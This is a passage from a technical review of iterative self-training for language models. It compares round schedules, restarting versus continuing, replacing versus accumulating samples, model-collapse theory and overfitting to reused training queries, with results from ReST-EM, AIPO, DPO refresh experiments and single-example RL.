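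The limited number of queries is a more basic problem. The developer wants the model to improve on every query of a certain kind, but L is an average over only the queries in the training set. A model that memorized one accepted solution to each training query would raise L to its maximum and might do no better on any new query. So the guarantee can hold on the training set while accuracy on unseen queries stays flat or falls. Singh and colleagues saw signs of this when training accuracy rose steadily over the rounds but test accuracy did not. As a precaution, their algorithm continues each M-step only while the reward on a separate validation set keeps improving.

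### Three rounds or one triple-sized batch

Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM with PaLM 2, a family of Google language models. They used 7,500 competition mathematics problems with known answers, taken from MATH, and 2,342 programming problems with unit tests, taken from the introductory part of APPS. In each round the model wrote 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, at a temperature of 0.7. Each batch therefore had 240,000 samples for MATH and about 150,000 for APPS before filtering.

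On MATH, the method improved test accuracy by 5.94 percentage points for the small model, PaLM 2-S, and by 6.34 for the large one, PaLM 2-L. Most of the improvement came in the first round, but further rounds still helped. On APPS, nearly all the gain came in the first round, and the second round made the model worse on the APPS test problems and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has less than a third as many queries as MATH.

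To separate the effect of rounds from the effect of more data, they ran a single round on MATH with three times as many solutions per problem, all from the original PaLM 2-L:

| Schedule on MATH | Relative number of samples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One round, triple-sized batch | 3 | 40.3% |
| Two rounds | 2 | 41% |
| Three rounds | 3 | 41.9% |

Two rounds used two-thirds as much sampling as the large batch and did slightly better. Three rounds used the same amount as the large batch and beat it by 1.6 points. These differences are small. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so a score near 41% has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of problems alone. Results also vary between training runs. In another experiment, a model trained on 4,000 queries did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000, and the researchers suggested this variance as a possible reason. They did not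 repeat the runs because of the cost. The comparison weakly favors several rounds on MATH, and the APPS results favor stopping after one.

Several rounds might do better than one large batch because the model can improve between rounds. Suppose the starting model solves a hard query 1% of the time. The chance of collecting at least one correct solution is 28% with 32 samples and 62% with 96. If training on other queries raises the model's success rate on this one to 5%, a second batch of only 32 samples has an 81% chance of containing a correct solution. The extra round helps when what the model learns from one query carries over to others, and helps less when the first round mostly teaches it to repeat solutions to particular training queries.

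### Smaller batches in preference training

*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test with direct preference optimization (DPO), which V-STaR uses to train its verifier on pairs of correct and wrong solutions. In each round, the latest model writes new instructions based on a pool of existing ones, then writes several responses to each new instruction. A reward model, PairRM, ranks the responses, and the best and worst form a training pair.

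Shen and colleagues fixed the total number of pairs and varied how many they used per round. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, more rounds with fewer pairs each gave higher peak scores and steadier training. Below a certain batch size, reducing it further helped only marginally, and switching more often between sampling and training made the loop harder to run efficiently. They settled on 20,000 pairs per round, which at 256 pairs per weight update is about 78 updates before the model writes a new batch.

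This result is less directly comparable to ReST-EM's than it seems. Each round used newly written instructions, so the loop had less opportunity to overfit a fixed set of queries. More rounds also let the model move further from its starting point, because DPO discourages the model from moving too far from a *reference model*, and Shen and colleagues replaced the reference with the latest model after every round. This could account for some of the gain.

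It could also account for some of the harm. Over the rounds, the model's responses grew much longer, a problem that Shen and colleagues call *length exploitation*. The judges in these tests are language models that tend to favor long answers, so longer answers can score higher without being more useful. The effect is visible after a single round. When Shen and colleagues replaced existing responses with the model's own and kept the same ranking method, the average response grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares responses, rose by 8.8 points, but by only 2.9 on the version that corrects for length.

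Shen and colleagues trace the problem partly to how similar a model's own responses are. On a measure of sentence similarity, the better and worse responses scored 0.86 when both came from the model itself, compared with 0.64 for responses from other sources. Such pairs are hard for the reward model to rank correctly, and DPO may push the model too strongly on the small differences between them. Define

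s = log [ p(better response) / p(worse response) ],

which measures how strongly a model prefers the better response. For each pair, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β · (s − s_ref) ),

where s_ref is the same quantity for the reference model, β controls the strength of the constraint, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. AIPO multiplies s_ref by 1 + α, with α between 0.03 and 0.07 in their search. This gives more weight to pairs on which the reference model agrees with the reward model, and less to pairs on which they disagree. AIPO also adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the better response, which keeps its probability from falling.

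With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AIPO had a length-corrected win rate of 46.2% and an average response length of 1,977 characters, compared with 38.8% and 2,066 characters for SPPO, an earlier iterative method. Shen and colleagues chose the best round by its score on Arena-Hard, one of their three test benchmarks, so AIPO's results may be somewhat inflated. The results suggest that a better loss can limit length exploitation, but a developer who uses many rounds with a learned reward should still track response length in every round.

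### How often to refresh the samples

The most direct evidence on batch size comes from an experiment in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that varied only how often the model wrote new samples. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and copied its latest weights to the sampling model every s updates. When s = 1, training is online, and the latest model writes every sample. If the sampling model is never refreshed, the starting model writes all the answers, as in one very large batch. Values in between correspond to rounds of different lengths.

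They also tested *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a popular online method. GRPO draws several answers to the same query and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

A(yᵢ) = r(yᵢ) − average reward of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. GRPO therefore trains the model directly on wrong answers, unlike STaR or ReST-EM. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, A is zero for each of them and the model learns nothing from that query.

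The training queries came from a pool of about 260,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The table gives average accuracy over 50 solutions per problem on three tests.

| Training method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| DPO, samples never refreshed | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
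| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO, refreshed every update | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Refreshing the samples raised the Math500 score by 3.5 to 5.2 points over the result from a single batch. The refresh interval made little difference. The four refreshed runs scored within 1.7 points of each other, with standard errors of about 1.1 to 1.3 points, and the run with the longest interval scored highest.

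They repeated the test on 1,000 real user requests, scored by a reward model. On the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, the single-batch run won 53.2% of comparisons. Refreshing every 10 updates raised this to 81.6%, and refreshing every update raised it to 83.1%. In this test, refreshing every 100 updates made training too unstable to use. The small number of queries may explain this. It took 32 updates to use all 1,000 requests, so 100 updates would have meant about three passes over the same increasingly outdated samples. The mathematics runs had a far larger pool of queries. The number of times the model trains on each sample may therefore be a better guide to when to refresh than the number of updates.

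These results concern DPO and may not carry over exactly to a loop that trains only on correct answers, but they suggest that a loop with frequent rounds can get much of the benefit of online training. Longer intervals between rounds let many machines write answers in parallel without waiting for new weights. Frequent refreshing does not remove the risk of lost variety. In all the mathematics runs with refreshed samples, the model's choice of next token became much less random during training.

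### Where developers use rounds now

For tasks with checkable answers, online reinforcement learning has largely replaced the repeated filtered fine-tuning used in STaR and ReST-EM. Its batches can be much smaller. In the reasoning stage, Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) used GRPO with groups of 32 answers and a batch size of 32, or about 1,000 answers per update if the batch size counts queries, while ReST-EM collected 240,000 answers on MATH before training on any of them. Some recent pipelines have no repeated rounds. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models that each went through supervised fine-tuning once and then reinforcement learning once, with programs checking the answers.

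Many pipelines still use filtered self-training between periods of reinforcement learning. One example is DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek first fine-tuned a base model on thousands of long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. When that stage converged, the developers sampled from the model, kept 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, and fine-tuned on the mixture. They finished with another stage of reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* describes this as a pipeline "rolled twice" and argues that developers with small budgets lose little by going through it once.

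Other developers explicitly train in repeated rounds. Reinforcement learning on agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools such as a search engine, is slow because each attempt takes a long time. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes running it until progress levels off, replacing the original fine-tuning data with the improved model's responses, training a new starting model on them, and resuming reinforcement learning with harder tasks. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar loop for a model that handles images and video. Its developers replace a training answer only when a reward model scores the new one higher, and they drop queries that the latest starting model always or never solves.

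A single round of filtered sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning can be large. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, sampled four attempts per query from the model produced by the first stage. Filtering left about one million examples, which were used to retrain the original pretrained model before the second stage. This turned the results of a compute-intensive stage into a reusable dataset.

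Repeated fine-tuning is not always self-training. *Limite 1B* (2026) alternates reinforcement learning with short fine-tuning stages meant to introduce new capabilities, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) adds a round of fine-tuning after reinforcement learning to fill gaps found in testing. Both use fine-tuning to add something the model lacks, which filtering its own answers may be unable to supply.

Automated theorem proving still works mainly in rounds. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, so almost no false positives pass the filter, and finding one proof can take many attempts. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) describes rounds of about ten million searches over roughly three million problems. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) uses a loop like STaR to shorten proofs. In each round, the model writes four simplifications of each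 of 145,000 proofs, and the developers train it on the shortest valid version if that is at least 20% shorter than the original. The shortened proofs become the next round's queries. *OProver* (2026) combines fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in each round and maintains a growing store of verified proofs.

Even with such a reliable filter, returns diminish. In *OptProver* (2026), a theorem prover improved sharply on both pass@1 and pass@32 in the first round, and by less in each later round. The paper suggests that the first round solves the easy and moderately hard problems, leaving later rounds with problems that need long proofs, where a single mistake makes the whole proof fail.

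Developers also use a round of training on filtered samples to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *T²PO* (2026) fine-tunes a model on its own high-scoring attempts at agent tasks so that it produces fewer malformed actions. Too many passes over this data weakened the model's reasoning and made the later reinforcement learning less effective, even though the fine-tuning loss kept falling.

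On-policy distillation has started to replace online reinforcement learning in some training pipelines. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training separate specialist models with fine-tuning and GRPO, then using on-policy distillation to combine more than ten of them into one model. The combined model writes its own answers and is trained to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. This replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. The model still learns from text it has written, but no filter discards the bad samples. *GLM-5* uses a similar method as its final stage to recover skills that the model lost while training on later objectives.

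A published pipeline shows what a developer did, but not that another schedule would have done worse. Where papers give results for single rounds, the gains can be modest. In *Athanor* (2026), AI agents doing training research chose to run one round of filtered self-training on their best model. They kept the shortest correct answer to each problem, 4,840 in all, and the average development score rose from 63.97 to 64.99. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports two rounds for a model that acts while still receiving information. On 200 test scenarios, the second round's best score was 2.5 points higher than the first's in one operating mode and 2.5 points lower in the other. The confidence intervals extended about six or seven points in each direction, so 200 scenarios were too few to show whether the second round had helped.

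## What each round starts from and which data it keeps

At the end of a round, a developer has a retrained model and a batch of accepted samples, and can carry either or both into the next round. With a base restart, the retrained model only generates the next batch, so the samples are the only link between rounds. A developer who continues from the latest model also keeps whatever it learned from earlier batches, good or bad. The choice of data therefore matters more with a restart. STaR restarts and trains only on the newest batch, so if its model solves a query in round 1 but fails it in round 3 and gets no hint, the next training set contains no solution to that query.

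Some published methods restart each round from the original model, while others continue training the model from the previous round. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) lists STaR, V-STaR and ReST-EM among the methods that restart. Among those that continue, it lists B-STaR, a variant that encourages more varied reasoning, and iterative reasoning preference optimization, which adds DPO to the loop. It calls continuing "accumulating", a word most other papers use for keeping old data.

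### The evidence for restarting

Singh and colleagues ran the most direct test of restarting. Their method, ReST-EM, starts again from the original model in every round to keep the trained model close to it. They ran the loop with and without restarts on the APPS programming problems, using a small PaLM 2 model specialized for code. The two resulting models did about equally well on the APPS test problems, but the one trained with restarts did substantially better on the separate HumanEval problems.

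So the restart seems to have protected skills outside the training dataset. It did not visibly reduce query overfitting, which would have shown up on the APPS test problems. Even with restarts, the second round made the model worse on those problems. The comparison covers only one model and one training dataset, and HumanEval is small enough that each problem is worth 0.6 points.

Singh and colleagues also tested their restarted models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and found no major loss on any task. This is reassuring about restarts, but they compared these models only with the original PaLM 2, so the result does not show that continuing from the previous round's model would have done worse.

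A second comparison is REST-PG, the method in *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (Salemi, Li and colleagues, 2025). It trains Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to write emails, abstracts, reviews and other texts as a particular user would. Before the loop starts, a larger model reads the user's earlier documents and the text the user actually wrote for the query, then summarizes the user's interests and style. The researchers fine-tune Gemma 2B to write such a summary followed by the text. The loop resembles ReST-EM, with 32 samples per query and a reward model that scores how closely each matches the user's real text.

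Salemi and colleagues ran one round of training from the fine-tuned model and one from the original Gemma 2B. Starting from the fine-tuned model gave 96% of the average score reached from the original, and worse results on all four kinds of text. They conclude that starting every round from the original model is more effective, because the model can learn to reason without being held to earlier patterns.

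The experiment does not quite support that conclusion, since it covers only one round. The fine-tuned model was also trained on summaries written by another model that could see the answer. These had not helped, as it averaged 0.391 on the tests, compared with 0.398 for a model fine-tuned on the users' texts alone. A model from an earlier round of the loop, trained on its own successful samples, might be a better starting point.

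### The case for continuing

Restarting takes more training because each new model has to relearn what the previous one had learned. STaR's rounds get longer and add up to about 47,000 training steps over 30 rounds, and only about a sixth of those steps train the final model. The rest train models used only to generate the next batch. A loop that continues from the previous model can keep every round short, but it doesn't reduce the sampling, which often takes more compute than the training.

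Training can continue from the previous round's model and still limit drift. ReST does so with a falling learning rate, which makes later steps change the weights less. Online reinforcement learning never restarts, and its success suggests that the drift is often tolerable.

Restarting from the original model loses more when each round is itself a run of reinforcement learning. *ReST-RL* (2025) starts each round from the previous round's model. The developer saves the beginnings of promising solutions, and the model practices writing new endings to them with GRPO. Restarting would discard the training from the previous run, except for what the saved beginnings preserve. A developer can also combine the two approaches. For Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, the developers sampled from a model trained with reinforcement learning and retrained the original on the filtered results.

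In preference training, the developer must also decide whether to update the reference model between rounds. If it stays fixed, earlier rounds may already have moved the trained model about as far from it as DPO's constraint allows, so the next round can add little. AIPO avoids this by updating the reference model after every round.

The effect is easy to calculate in the ideal case. Let r(x, y) be the reward that explains the preferences between answers. A model that minimizes the DPO loss exactly gives each answer a probability proportional to

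p_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

where p_ref is the reference model's probability and β is the strength of the constraint. If the reward stays the same and the reference moves after every round, the model after three rounds is proportional to the original reference times exp(3r/β). One round with a constraint a third as strong would give the same model. A moving reference thus weakens the constraint a little more in each round. This helps if the reward is accurate, but it also gives the model more room to exploit a flawed one, for example by writing longer answers.

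### Replacing or accumulating old samples

The developer must also decide what to do with earlier batches. Most of the theory on this comes from research on model collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied the choice in linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly.

The first model in their analysis learns from T real data points. Each point has d input numbers and a label, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The model estimates the weights by least squares. It then writes new labels for the same inputs, again with random noise, and the next model learns from these. If the inputs are independent and equally variable, the first model's expected squared error is

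e = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

If each new set of labels replaces the last, every model keeps the previous model's errors and adds new ones from the latest noise. Because the noise in different rounds is independent, the expected errors add up, and the nth model has an error of n·e, where e is the expected error from one round. Earlier researchers had already proved this linear growth.

Now suppose that the data accumulate. In round n, the newest labels make up only 1/n of the training data. Write ŵₙ for the estimated weights after round n, and uₙ for the mistake that the newest noise would cause on its own. Fitting the older data gives ŵₙ₋₁, and fitting the newest labels alone gives ŵₙ₋₁ + uₙ. Fitting everything together averages the two in proportion to their size, so

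ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + uₙ/n.

The expected squared error is therefore

e · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times e. After ten rounds, the error is 10e with replacement and 1.55e with accumulation.

Accumulation also gives later models more data. To separate out this effect, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third case, in which the developer discards the old labels but generates n times as many new ones in round n. The error is then e · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is only 2.9e after ten rounds but grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of n. Small language models trained from scratch on generated children's stories behaved similarly.

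The error bound for accumulation holds even though real data make up an ever smaller share of the training set. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this share only approaches zero, whereas under replacement it drops to zero immediately. But a bounded error can still be larger than the first model's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can add so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained only on the real data. It also describes combining the original data with only the newest synthetic batch, which avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small.

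### When batches grow in every round

Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves that models collapse in regression and in fitting a bell curve unless the developer keeps old data or increases the amount of data fast enough. This suggests that a developer who can generate ever larger batches might not need the old ones. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, go further and conclude that keeping old data brings no extra benefit when the number of samples grows every round.

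Their result is for a very simple language model that estimates the probability of each next token in a given context by counting how often that token appears there in the training data. The first model learns from n₀ real tokens. In each later round t, the previous model generates nₜ tokens, where nₜ grows without limit, and no real data are added. The error when data accumulate then settles above R₀, the first model's expected error. Since old data also take up storage, Bakshi and Chakraborty recommend training on the newest batch alone.

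The result shows that accumulation cannot improve on the first model. It does not show that replacement works equally well, and their formulas imply that it doesn't. Let V be the expected error of a model that has collapsed completely and always produces the same token. With replacement, the error Rₜ after round t satisfies

V − Rₜ = (1 − 1/nₜ) · (V − Rₜ₋₁),

so each round brings the model closer to collapse by a fraction 1/nₜ of the remaining distance. With accumulation, the fraction is nₜ/Sₜ² instead, where Sₜ is the total number of tokens so far. Because Sₜ is larger than nₜ, this fraction is always smaller. In this setting, accumulation therefore always gives a lower error than replacement.

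The table applies these formulas to a model that starts with 1,000 real tokens and goes through ten rounds of generated data. It gives the final error as a multiple of R₀.

| Tokens generated in round t | Replace old data | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 × t | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 × t² | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Larger batches reduce the difference between replacing old data and accumulating it, but don't eliminate it. If batches grow linearly, replacement still leads to complete collapse in the long run, while quadratic growth prevents it. Bakshi and Chakraborty found the same pattern in their own experiment with a small GPT-2 model and film plots. The model collapsed when linearly growing batches replaced the old data, but didn't get much worse when the data accumulated.

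Replacing old data is easier to justify when new real data arrive in every round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also describes this approach as an alternative to accumulation. If a fixed share α of each batch is real, training on only the newest batch multiplies the inherited error by about (1 − α)², so at α = 0.25 about 56% of the old error remains after each round. With growing batches, the error eventually falls to zero. Accumulation can slow this decline because the training set still contains samples from early, less accurate models.

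### What changes with a correctness filter

None of these models includes a correctness filter, which limits what we can conclude from them about a self-training loop. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove, for a broad class of error measures, that generated data cannot improve on the best use of the original data unless the generated data add information about the truth. A filter that uses an answer file adds such information, so it could make later models better than the first, even if the developer discards every old batch.

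Self-training also has a different goal from the regression analysis, which counts any departure from the original distribution as an error. A self-training loop is supposed to change the distribution by making correct answers more likely. A correct solution from round 1 is also still correct in round 5, and it may be the only one the loop has found to a hard query. The main danger in keeping old solutions is that some may be false positives, which every later model would also learn from.

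The theory may still apply to features the filter ignores, such as the choice of method or writing style. Keeping earlier samples should slow the loss of rare but correct methods, although the regression results cannot show by how much.

### Better data or more data

A loop that accumulates samples makes gains hard to interpret, because the training set grows while the model improves. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) first tried accumulating several solutions per question. This improved the model, but they could not tell whether the gain came from better solutions or from more of them, so they designed their loop to separate the two effects.

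In the final version, called Think, Prune, Train, the model writes ten solutions to each training problem, and a program removes those with wrong answers. The developers keep at most one solution per problem and, for GSM8K, train on 2,000 of these chosen at random. Each round continues from the latest model, makes one pass over the new solutions, and discards those from earlier rounds. The developers also trained the original model once on larger sets of its own correct solutions. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters.

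| Training | Total solutions | Pass@1 on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9% |
| One round | 2,000 | 52.5% |
| One round | 4,000 | 54.8% |
| One round | 6,000 | 51.6% |
| Two rounds of 2,000 | 4,000 | 56.0% |
| Three rounds of 2,000 | 6,000 | 56.9% |
| Four rounds of 2,000 | 8,000 | 57.6% |

Each round's dataset was the same size, but a model that continues through four rounds has learned from 8,000 solutions in total, so the fairest comparisons are between rows with equal totals. Three rounds beat one by 5.3 points when both used 6,000 solutions in total, and two rounds beat one by 1.2 points when both used 4,000. The test used 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of up to about 2.2 points, and the small gains after the second round could be chance. The larger Gemma-2-9B improved from 66.4% to 81.1% in its first round and to only 82.4% after two more.

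Some of the first-round gain may also come from the model learning the expected format, since answers that didn't match it exactly were marked wrong. Formatting is less likely to explain why three rounds did better than one large batch, because both models trained on thousands of correctly formatted answers.

The experiment shows that a filtered loop can improve for at least a few rounds while replacing all its data and never restarting. It does not show that replacement is better than accumulation, because Costello and colleagues give no scores for the accumulating version. They suggest that accumulation would be better for a developer who cares more about variety than single-answer accuracy.

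### Adding human-written solutions

Unlike ReST, ReST-EM leaves out human solutions because, Singh and colleagues say, they may not be available and may not be the best ones to learn from. To test whether model-written solutions might be better, they took about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once. They trained one copy of the model on a human solution to each problem and another on a model-written solution to each. The copy trained on model-written solutions did better. Singh and colleagues suspect that these solutions are easier to learn from because they resemble what the model would write anyway.

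Costello and colleagues found the same for single answers on GSM8K, but not for repeated attempts. Gemma-2-2B scored 44.0% on pass@1 and 85.6% on pass@20 after training on 6,000 human solutions, and 51.6% and 81.0% after training on 6,000 of its own. The human solutions may have shown the model methods it rarely used. The higher pass@20 could be worth the lower pass@1 in a loop that depends on finding at least one correct solution to each hard query.

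Costello and colleagues also tried mixing human solutions with the model's own on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Training on 1,000 solutions, half from each source, gave a pass@1 of 1.0%, compared with 0.84% for the model's solutions alone and 0.60% for human ones. A second round on mixed data lowered the score to 0.87%, and they report that repeated rounds with mixed data consistently failed. They suggest that human data disrupt the loop. However, with only 140 test problems, 1% corresponds to between one and two solved problems, so these figures are weak evidence of whether mixing helps or hurts.

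## How a loop overfits its training queries

STaR and ReST-EM reset the model and replace its samples between rounds, but they reuse the same queries and reference answers. Every accepted solution ends with the known answer. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model the answers to the training queries along with a way of reasoning, and only the reasoning can help with new queries.

### When the model already knows the answer

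Checking the final answer tests a model's reasoning only while the model needs reasoning to reach that answer. Once the model has memorized that the answer to a query is 45, it can write a careful derivation, a muddled one, or one for a different problem, and the check will accept any of them that ends in 45.

The earlier formula for lucky guesses also covers memorized answers. In it, s is the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and g is the chance that any other attempt gets the right answer. For a numerical answer, luck alone might give a g of 1%. Memorizing the answer raises g toward 100%, but only on the training queries. The table keeps s at 40% throughout.

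| Chance of the right answer without sound reasoning (g) | Samples that pass the filter | Accepted samples with unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 43% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% |

In this example, accuracy on the training queries rises from 41% to 100%. Accuracy on new queries stays at 41% because the model has no answers to recall for them. The train-test gap therefore grows from zero to 59 points, although the reasoning has not changed. In the last row, the filter accepts every sample, so the loop has almost nothing left to learn from. In a real loop, s usually improves as well, which makes it hard to separate the effect of recall from that of better reasoning.

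*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) provides direct evidence that models memorize what they write on the way to a correct answer, including false statements. Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models with GRPO on questions about stories and on trivia, making one pass over 3,609 questions in each case. They collected false statements from reasoning that had ended in a correct answer, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and tested the model on it before and after the update that rewarded the reasoning. The models chose the false statement 4.8 percentage points more often afterward, compared with an increase of 0.2 points for false statements about held-out questions, which had earned no reward. The increase was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the statement later in its reasoning. The effect is modest, though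 it appeared after one pass, and the questions were factual, with little to derive.

A model that has memorized its training queries can also gain little from a later stage of training on them. *Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026* (2026) describes a small video model that showed no reproducible gain on held-out questions when GRPO was applied after supervised training. Its developers suspect that the model had already seen the suitable queries in supervised training, so the rising reward reflected memorization. Only about 25 videos were both unseen and of the right kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a similar risk in filtered fine-tuning, where reusing every prompt from the first fine-tuning stage is the simplest choice but can cause some overfitting.

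### Why a base restart does not stop it

A base restart erases whatever the previous model memorized. The samples can bring it back:

1. In round 1, the model trains on accepted solutions and memorizes the answers to some queries.
2. That model writes the batch for round 2. Where it can recall the answer, the filter also accepts its weaker rationales.
3. The developer returns to the original model, which has memorized none of these answers, and trains it on the new batch. Each solution in the batch again ends with the known answer.
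4. The new model memorizes the answers too, this time along with rationales that the filter barely tested.

ReST-EM keeps up to ten correct solutions per round for each of 7,500 MATH queries, so three rounds produce at most 225,000 solutions. That is up to 30 per query, all with the same final answer. The actual total is lower because the model found a correct solution to only about 5,000 of the queries. If training restarts from the base model each round, the final model trains on at most ten solutions per query, and the earlier ones affect it only through the models that generated the later batches. A model carried over from round to round would train on up to 30. In either case, each extra pass over a batch adds up to ten more exposures to the same answer per query.

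So a restart reduces the exposure without removing its cause. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe self-training on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a restart and 1,000 examples from a stronger model in every round. They report that such self-training can still make a model worse on difficult tasks like this one. They attribute this to the data, which contained many solutions to easy queries, few to hard ones, and much repetitive reasoning. Memorized answers would worsen the imbalance between easy and hard queries, because a query becomes easy once the model knows its answer.

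### The train-test gap in ReST-EM

The best-known evidence of query overfitting in a filtered loop comes from Singh and colleagues, who tracked accuracy on training and test problems after every round of ReST-EM. Training accuracy rose by about the same amount in each round on both MATH and APPS. After the first round, however, test accuracy rose only slightly on MATH and fell on APPS, the smaller set, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting.

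The widening gap is clear evidence that later rounds helped mostly with the training queries, but much weaker evidence that the number of queries was the reason. The comparison uses two datasets and a few runs, and the datasets differ in more than size. MATH contains mathematics problems with an answer file, while APPS contains programming problems with unit tests. Singh and colleagues also drew twice as many samples per query for APPS, and they measured the gap with their large general model on MATH and a smaller coding model on APPS. Any of these differences could have contributed. For example, unit tests can miss errors, so the APPS model may have trained on incorrect programs that passed.

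A better test would run several rounds on a subset of MATH as small as APPS. Singh and colleagues varied the number of MATH queries, but only for a single round, where 1,000 queries were enough for a significant gain. Training on a small set can therefore produce general improvement at first, but they didn't test what happens when later rounds reuse the same queries.

Test scores can also level off for reasons unrelated to memorization. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) reports loops with four models in which progress stopped after the third round, as difficult queries gradually disappeared from the training data. That would explain flat test scores, but not why accuracy on the training queries kept rising. A loss of variety doesn't seem to explain the MATH results either. After ReST-EM, the large model beat the original on pass@k at every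 k tested, and a majority vote among 64 answers was right on 48.8% of test problems, up from 44.0%. These results compare the trained model only with the original, so some variety may have been lost after the first round.

### Training on a single query

Repeating queries is not always harmful. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that training on a single query can improve a model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, filling each batch with 128 copies of the same problem and having the model write eight solutions to each copy, or 1,024 new solutions per step. The problem asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The model could already do every step reliably except the last, a cube root.

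Training on a single problem, about a sail, raised accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on 1,209 problems raised it to 73.6%. The model had nearly mastered the sail problem within 100 steps, but its average score on six mathematics tests rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. When a geometry problem replaced the sail problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement *post-saturation generalization*.

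The model eventually overfit its one query. By step 1,860, its solutions to the sail problem were a jumble of several languages that contained the correct calculation. This is an extreme case of a rationale that no longer affects whether the answer passes the check. But on MATH500, the same model still wrote readable solutions and got 74.0% of them right. Bad reasoning on a training query doesn't necessarily spread to other queries, at least not quickly.

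This undermines the case against repetition less than the headline figures suggest, because much of the gain did not come from better reasoning. The original model often failed to put its answer in the required box or repeated itself until it ran out of space. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for any answer that the program could read, right or wrong, MATH500 accuracy reached 65.4%. A correct format therefore accounts for up to 29 of the 37 points gained. Training on most of the other single problems they tried also raised the score by about 30 points or more, and the weaker ones roughly matched the format reward. The sail problem added about 7 points beyond the format reward on MATH500 and 6 on the six-test average.

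The choice of model also matters. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the sail problem raised the six-test average only from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it to 19.8%. In *Prompt replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) found that a Qwen2.5 model trained on the same 32 queries at every step did as well as one trained on 13,000. They judged the comparison invalid because models in this family can improve even when the rewards are random, and they used other models for their main results.

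The experiment shows that a model can train on one query for a long time and still get better, or at least no worse, on others. It is weaker evidence that one query can teach new skills. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original model already had the ability.

### Reusing queries many times

Few developers would train on one query, but many train repeatedly on a limited set. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this repetition more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and kept the total amount of training fixed, so one run might use the full set of problems once and another might use a twenty-fifth of it 25 times. The smaller sets had the same mix of difficulty, and each configuration was run three times. On 500 held-out problems from the same source, they found no significant drop in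 performance with up to 25 repetitions. At 100 repetitions, the models clearly overfitted.

ReST-EM visited each APPS query comparatively few times over its two rounds, so the number of visits alone cannot explain why its test score fell.

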